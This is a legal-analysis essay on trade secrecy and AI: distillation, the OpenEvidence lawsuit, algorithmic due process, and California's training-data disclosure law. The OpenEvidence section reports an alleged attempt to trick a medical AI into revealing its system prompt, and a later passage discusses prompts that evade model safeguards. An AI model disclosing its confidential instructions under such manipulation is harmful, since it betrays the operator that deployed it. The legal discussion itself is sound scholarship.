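Distillation is a standard research technique as well as a way to copy a competitor. Researchers at Stanford built a small model called Alpaca by starting from Meta's Llama weights and training on ChatGPT's answers to their queries. OpenAI complained that DeepSeek had used the technique "inappropriately". Hrdy notes that DeepSeek's makers say they developed their model independently. If that is untrue, she thinks they could be liable under trade secret law, since courts have treated scraping as improper means in software cases, especially when the terms of use prohibited it.

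On June 6, 2026, The New York Times reported that Anthropic and other American companies were still accusing Chinese rivals of using distillation to catch up quickly. Sarah Tishler told the newspaper that it was unclear whether this was illegal. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* (2026), some scholars argue that distillation violates the DTSA, but courts have not explicitly decided the question.

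Before a court considers improper means, the developer has to identify a secret that the rival acquired. A single answer is hardly secret, since the developer gives it to a customer who is usually free to share it. The developer might argue that a large enough collection of answers reveals something that no single answer does. *Compulife* would support this argument, but a model's answers are not pieces of its weights. A rival who trains on them gets a model that behaves similarly but has different weights. The developer would need to show that the answers disclosed something more specific, such as confidential training examples that the model had memorized.

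Some techniques recover parts of a closed model. Henderson and Lemley cite research that used a model's outputs to find the exact values in certain layers. This gives a developer a much clearer secret to sue over. But they also say that extracting values this way is closer to traditional reverse engineering than distillation is, so Hrdy's rule would be more likely to protect the extraction.

A rival might use an automated program to send a closed model a million questions, then train a competing model on the answers. If the developer can show that the answers together reveal a trade secret, the legal outcome depends on how the rival got access to the model.

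If the developer offered the service without restrictive terms, it has no contract claim. It could still cite *Compulife* and argue that the rival used a bot to collect far more than a person could have gathered by hand. Under Hrdy's rule, the rival should win if the court accepts distillation as reverse engineering, because the rival studied a product the developer offered to the public. The developer might also struggle to show that it took reasonable precautions.

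If the rival clicked to accept a ban on training competing models, the developer has a plausible contract claim, subject to Henderson and Lemley's objections. Its misappropriation claim is also stronger under *Compulife*, because it can point to a knowing breach as well as the scale of the collection. Hrdy's rule would still block the misappropriation claim. Only the rival would be liable for the breach, not a third company that later received the answers.

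If the developer barred competitors from opening accounts and the rival accepted the same terms under a false identity, the contract claim is at least as strong, and the developer might add a claim for fraud. *Compulife* would again support a misappropriation claim, but the developer would no longer need to rely on the bot, because the DTSA lists misrepresentation as an improper means. Hrdy's rule may not protect this rival, because the official comment to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act says that reverse engineering is lawful only if the person acquired the product fairly and honestly. But the deception has to matter, so a rival that could have asked the same questions through a public page without an account could argue that it gained nothing from the false name.

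### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

OpenEvidence, which runs an AI model that answers medical questions, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical in a Massachusetts federal court on February 26, 2025. OpenEvidence let members of the public ask two questions a week and gave licensed medical professionals unlimited access. It alleged that Pathway had gained unlimited access with someone else's medical identification number and then tried to trick the model into revealing its system prompt, which OpenEvidence called its "crown jewel". It sued for misappropriation under the DTSA and for breach of its terms of use. It also brought claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works.

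That June, Pathway Medical asked the court to dismiss the case. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) described the dispute as being about a single 15-minute chat in which the model revealed no secrets. Pathway argued that misappropriation requires someone to acquire, use or disclose a secret, so a failed attempt doesn't count. It also complained that OpenEvidence had never described the contents of its system prompt, even under seal.

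The two companies also disagreed about the identification number. Pathway said that its chief medical officer was a licensed Canadian doctor with no American number to enter, and that he had registered under his real name and email address. It added that he could have typed the same questions into OpenEvidence's public page without an account. Pathway also accused an OpenEvidence engineer of posing as a doctor to use Pathway's product.

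Pathway's argument that it had not agreed to the terms of use was less convincing, because its chief medical officer had registered. Pathway pointed out that unregistered visitors were never asked to accept the terms, but that would not matter if registration required him to accept them.

Pathway relied on the principle that breaking a public website's terms is not enough for liability to contest the hacking claim. The Supreme Court had narrowed the hacking law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and Henderson and Lemley read that decision as ruling out claims based only on a breach of terms. Pathway contested the DMCA claim by citing the Copyright Office's view that prompts designed to evade a model's safeguards do not bypass a technical protection in the sense the law requires.

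The court never resolved these arguments. OpenEvidence had also sued Doximity, which then bought Pathway, and the case against Pathway ended. According to Written Description, the case against Doximity was still going on October 24, 2025.

The suit also left open whether a system prompt can be a trade secret. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Will AI Upend IP?*, note that courts usually protect a program's hidden design far more than its visible features. A system prompt resembles source code in that it shapes the product's behavior and users don't normally see it. But software is difficult to decompile, whereas a language model generally answers what users ask and may disclose the prompt itself. Troutman Pepper Locke observes that users can also infer some of the instructions from the responses, such as how to format answers and whether to show sources.

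Pathway noted that Anthropic publishes its system prompts. This raises doubts about how much commercial value such instructions have, though it doesn't make OpenEvidence's prompt public. OpenEvidence would have needed to show that its prompt was valuable because competitors did not know it.

Gershenson and Pope think a court could treat these prompting techniques either as improper means, especially if they violate the terms of use, or as something closer to reverse engineering. If courts take the second view, Gershenson and Pope expect new competitors to build on information extracted from existing models, which might slightly reduce the incentive to develop new ones. Developers could respond by making their models better at resisting attempts to extract the prompts, which would also strengthen the argument that the prompts are trade secrets.

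## When should secrecy yield to public scrutiny?

Reverse engineering, which Hrdy defends, helps rivals who can buy a product or send it queries. It does little to help a prisoner whose parole depends partly on a score from software that only the state can run. Fromer's disclosure and licensing remedies would also mainly help competitors. Katyal writes about the people such software scores, and her case for disclosure doesn't depend on how competitive the market is.

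### Katyal's paradox

Katyal begins with a hearing at New York's City Hall in October 2017. A bill before the council would have made city agencies publish the source code of automated systems they used to target services, penalties or policing. Nearly everyone welcomed the idea of transparency, but critics warned that publication would expose the city's systems to security risks. The council eventually created a task force to study the city's algorithms.

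American governments have used algorithms in parole decisions, tax audits, Medicaid and teacher evaluations. Private companies own much of this software and treat the code as a trade secret. Katyal sees a constitutional problem, because due process generally entitles people to know why the government is taking away their liberty or benefits and to contest the decision, which they can't do effectively if the calculation is secret.

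The paradox she describes is that hidden source code often comes from "the most public of origins" and has "the most public of implications". She blames intellectual property law because it lets a developer protect the same program under copyright and patent law, which aim to spread knowledge, and under trade secret law, which protects concealment.

Courts have given the due process argument a mixed reception. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a proprietary risk score at sentencing, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence and came with warnings about its limits. In 2017, a federal judge in Houston let a due process claim proceed for teachers who couldn't check the secret calculations behind their performance ratings. But the judge thought the remedy would be to overturn the school district's policy and leave the vendor's trade secrets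 intact. On that view, due process limits how a government can use a secret algorithm but doesn't necessarily give anyone a right to see it.

Outsiders can also find some problems without the code. In an investigation that Katyal cites, the news organization ProPublica compared the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal records. It found that the software wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at about twice the rate of white defendants. But a defendant can't learn from a statistical pattern whether the software got their own score wrong.

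Katyal wrote mainly about source code and, in a footnote, left training data for future research. This gap is significant for machine learning because the code that trains a model reveals little about what the model learned. The weights contain what it learned, but a defendant who received them couldn't determine from them the reasons for a score. An expert would probably learn more by running the model on test cases and examining its training data.

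### Reforms short of abolition

Katyal recommends a "nuanced, granular approach" rather than an overhaul of the whole system. One proposal would make developers choose one form of protection instead of combining copyright with trade secrecy. Another would tighten the copyright deposit rules that let developers block out secret code. This would pressure developers to disclose, but many would probably choose secrecy and never register.

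Procurement contracts look more promising. Before a government buys risk-assessment software, it can require the vendor to let defendants' experts inspect the software. A vendor that agrees would have trouble claiming later that the government took its property. An agency with little money or technical knowledge might still accept whatever terms the vendor offers. Governments could also use open code, which anyone can inspect, although the security objection from the New York hearing would apply.

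For disputes that reach court, Katyal proposes identification and filtration. The owner would have to say exactly what its secret is, and the court would set aside whatever is public or otherwise unprotected. For example, if a vendor's statistical method appears in textbooks, only the weight it gives each factor might be secret. The court could then order controlled disclosure, in which selected people see what remains secret under a duty of confidence.

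In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), Rebecca Wexler argues that companies should not be able to withhold relevant evidence from criminal defendants by claiming a trade secret privilege, because a court can protect the secret with an order that restricts who sees it and how they use it. This seems right, since a defendant is rarely a competitor, and avoiding a wrongful conviction matters more than the risk that a defense expert will leak some code. But access won't help much if the defendant can't afford an expert.

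### Secrets that outsiders can't evaluate

Some of what companies withhold isn't a trade secret. In *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* (2021), Charles Tait Graves and Katyal criticize the use of trade secrecy to keep information from the public and regulators when the aim has little to do with competition. The statutory definition gives courts some basis for rejecting these claims, because it requires that others could profit from the information. A company may want to hide evidence that its hiring software discriminates because the evidence could bring lawsuits and bad publicity, but a competitor couldn't use it to build a better product.

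Deciding whether to disclose information is harder when it is useful to competitors and may also reveal harm. *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan, 2025) describes a hypothetical music streaming service that spends millions of dollars on an algorithm to match songs to listeners' moods. The service might not make this investment if an employee could take the algorithm to a rival. But the algorithm might also reduce musicians' royalties or discriminate against independent artists. A judge can't tell whether disclosure would do more good than harm until someone has examined the algorithm, and a public examination would destroy the secret. The same problem arises with fracking chemicals, clinical trial data and the flight control systems of Boeing's 737 MAX.

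Buccafusco and colleagues consider two ways to screen out harmful secrets and reject both. The legal test for a trade secret shows only that the owner values secrecy. A tax on trade secrets would work only if it deterred harmful ones more than useful ones, but a company with wrongdoing to hide might be willing to pay more than anyone. If the tax applied only to harmful secrets, someone would first have to identify them. Buccafusco and colleagues therefore settle for piecemeal limits that vary with context, which they consider the best politically feasible option.

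This paradox comes partly from limited resources. Buccafusco and colleagues accept that an owner can show information to a judge or regulator and keep it a trade secret, but they object that courts and agencies often can't afford to analyze it properly. A better-funded agency could examine the streaming algorithm in confidence, although journalists and researchers might still notice things the agency missed. Varying the limits also makes sense because a defendant facing prison has a much stronger claim to see an algorithm than a listener who wonders how a playlist works.

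### California's training data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the training data for generative AI systems they offer to Californians, even for free. It covers systems released since January 1, 2022, with exceptions for certain security, aviation and military systems.

The summary must address 12 topics, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). They include:

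- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how many data points they contain and of what types
- whether they include personal information or material protected by intellectual property rights
- when the developer collected the data, and whether and why it cleaned or processed them
- whether it used synthetic data.

Developers can give ranges and estimates for datasets that keep changing, and they don't have to list individual works. The law sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

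How much the law reveals depends on how much detail a "high-level" summary must include, which the statute doesn't specify. OpenAI's summary lists broad categories, such as public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. An illustrator couldn't tell from this whether OpenAI had used a particular drawing. A more specific summary might name a pirate library or a licensed archive, which would help authors and artists but also show rivals where to look for data.

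### Does publication take a developer's property?

xAI sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025, and posted a limited summary of its own the next day. Its complaint said that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, reports. The company argued that forced publication would destroy this value and therefore take its property without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires. It also argued that the law violated its freedom of speech and was unconstitutionally vague.

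The leading case on trade secrets as property is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Pesticide makers had to submit safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency, which could disclose some of it to the public and use it when considering competitors' applications. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects trade secrets as property, but that whether there was a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee would be a taking. The Court found no taking for data submitted before 1972, when there was no such guarantee, or after 1978, when Monsanto knew that the agency might disclose its data but submitted them anyway in return for permission to sell its products.

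xAI discussed this precedent in *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (March 2026), which supported drugmakers challenging an Oregon price-disclosure law. The brief stresses that Monsanto could expect confidentiality even though its industry had been heavily regulated for decades. That is true of the data from 1972 to 1978, but the brief leaves out the periods for which Monsanto lost.

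AB 2013 would be easier to defend for newer models, because developers have known since California enacted it in September 2024 that they would have to publish something. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that applying it to earlier models could strengthen a takings claim. But Congress had explicitly promised Monsanto confidentiality, and xAI has not pointed to a comparable promise from California. On the other hand, Monsanto got a federal license in return for its data, whereas xAI doesn't need a license from California to offer a chatbot. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the ability to sell an ordinary product, in that case raisins, as a special government benefit.

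xAI may also be asking for the wrong remedy. The Takings Clause requires the government to pay for property and doesn't generally forbid it from taking property for public use. In *Monsanto*, the Court refused to block the pesticide law because the company could sue for compensation afterward.

### The March 2026 ruling

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction that would have suspended enforcement of California's AI training data law during the lawsuit. He agreed that xAI had standing because it faced a credible risk of enforcement, but he thought its takings claim was too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The company had acknowledged that AI developers often use overlapping datasets. It had not alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive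 way.

The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle but wanted to know what xAI's secrets were, a request that resembles the identification step Katyal recommends. Describing the secrets publicly would defeat the purpose of the lawsuit, but courts can receive confidential evidence under seal. In its brief three weeks later, xAI called its combination of training data "unique" but did not explain why.

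The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal concluded that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use to choose between AI products. The state therefore had to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary, a less demanding test than courts apply to most compelled speech. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but to get an injunction xAI had to show that it was likely to win. He found the argument that the word "dataset" was vague less convincing, since xAI had used the word throughout its own complaint.

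### The appeal

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. AB 2013 remains in force. xAI argues that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI still hasn't identified a trade secret it would have to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

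Most of the outside briefs concern speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that users need the information both as consumers and as citizens, and that the law doesn't appear to burden xAI unduly (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). In another brief, AI researchers and two policy organizations warn that keeping training data secret can conceal personal information and illegal material in it (MLex, *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law*, 2026). A high-level summary might not reveal this material either, since a developer can name a source without knowing everything in it.

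The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed a third brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups. *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (2026) compares the required summary to an ingredient label, which tells consumers what a product contains without giving away the recipe. The comparison is helpful, but the choice of training data may be a large part of a model's recipe. The comparison also doesn't settle the property question, on which xAI cites a 2002 case where a federal appeals court stopped Massachusetts from forcing tobacco companies to disclose secret ingredients.

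The scholars who joined LASST specialize in the First Amendment, according to its press release. Intellectual-property scholars do not appear to have filed their own brief, so the appeal court may hear little from the people who have written most about whether such data deserve protection.

The Supreme Court could change the rules before the case ends. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the Oregon drug-price law by two votes to one, partly because it reasoned that companies in a highly regulated industry should expect new disclosure rules. California has made a similar argument about AI. The drugmakers have asked the Supreme Court to decide whether companies in highly regulated industries always lack a reasonable expectation of keeping their trade secrets, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026). On June 22, 2026, the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear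 the drugmakers' case (Moreno, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, 2026).

The Oregon law protects trade secrets more than AB 2013 does. Companies report to the state, which can publish trade secrets only if it decides that the public interest requires it, according to PYMNTS. In its *Brief in Opposition* (2026), Oregon argues that the mere possibility of publication doesn't make the whole law a taking. AB 2013 requires developers to publish their summaries directly, so California can't rely on the same argument and has to argue instead that the summaries needn't contain any secrets.

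### Publication or confidential access?

California also has a law, SB 53, that relies more on confidentiality. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, but lets them redact trade secrets. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state's public reports leave out trade secrets. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of takings claims, though they may also reduce transparency.

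A legislature could apply SB 53's approach to training data, although SB 53 itself doesn't give officials general access to training data or weights. The results would differ considerably from those of AB 2013. Suppose a developer finds that licensed transcripts of medical appointments make its model much better at answering health questions. Under AB 2013, it might have to name the owner of the transcripts and say whether they contain personal information. Patients could then ask how the owner got permission to sell them, and a rival could approach the same owner for a license. The developer would permanently lose secrecy in its choice of source, but could still protect how it filtered the transcripts and mixed them with other data.

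If the developer instead showed the transcripts to a regulator or an independent auditor under a duty of confidence, rivals would learn nothing and the whole combination could remain a trade secret. An auditor could also learn far more about privacy violations from the transcripts than from a summary. But patients would have to trust the auditor to ask the right questions and tell them about any problems. They would have more reason to do so if the law required the auditor to publish its findings without the underlying data.

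Publication suits basic facts that many people can use and that give rivals little help, such as whether a model's training data include personal information. Confidential access is better for detailed data and model weights, provided the recipients have the skill and money to examine them. A criminal defendant's own expert has to be able to test the software on the facts of the case, under the kind of protective order that Wexler recommends, because a summary of what went into the model or an auditor's general approval is not specific enough.
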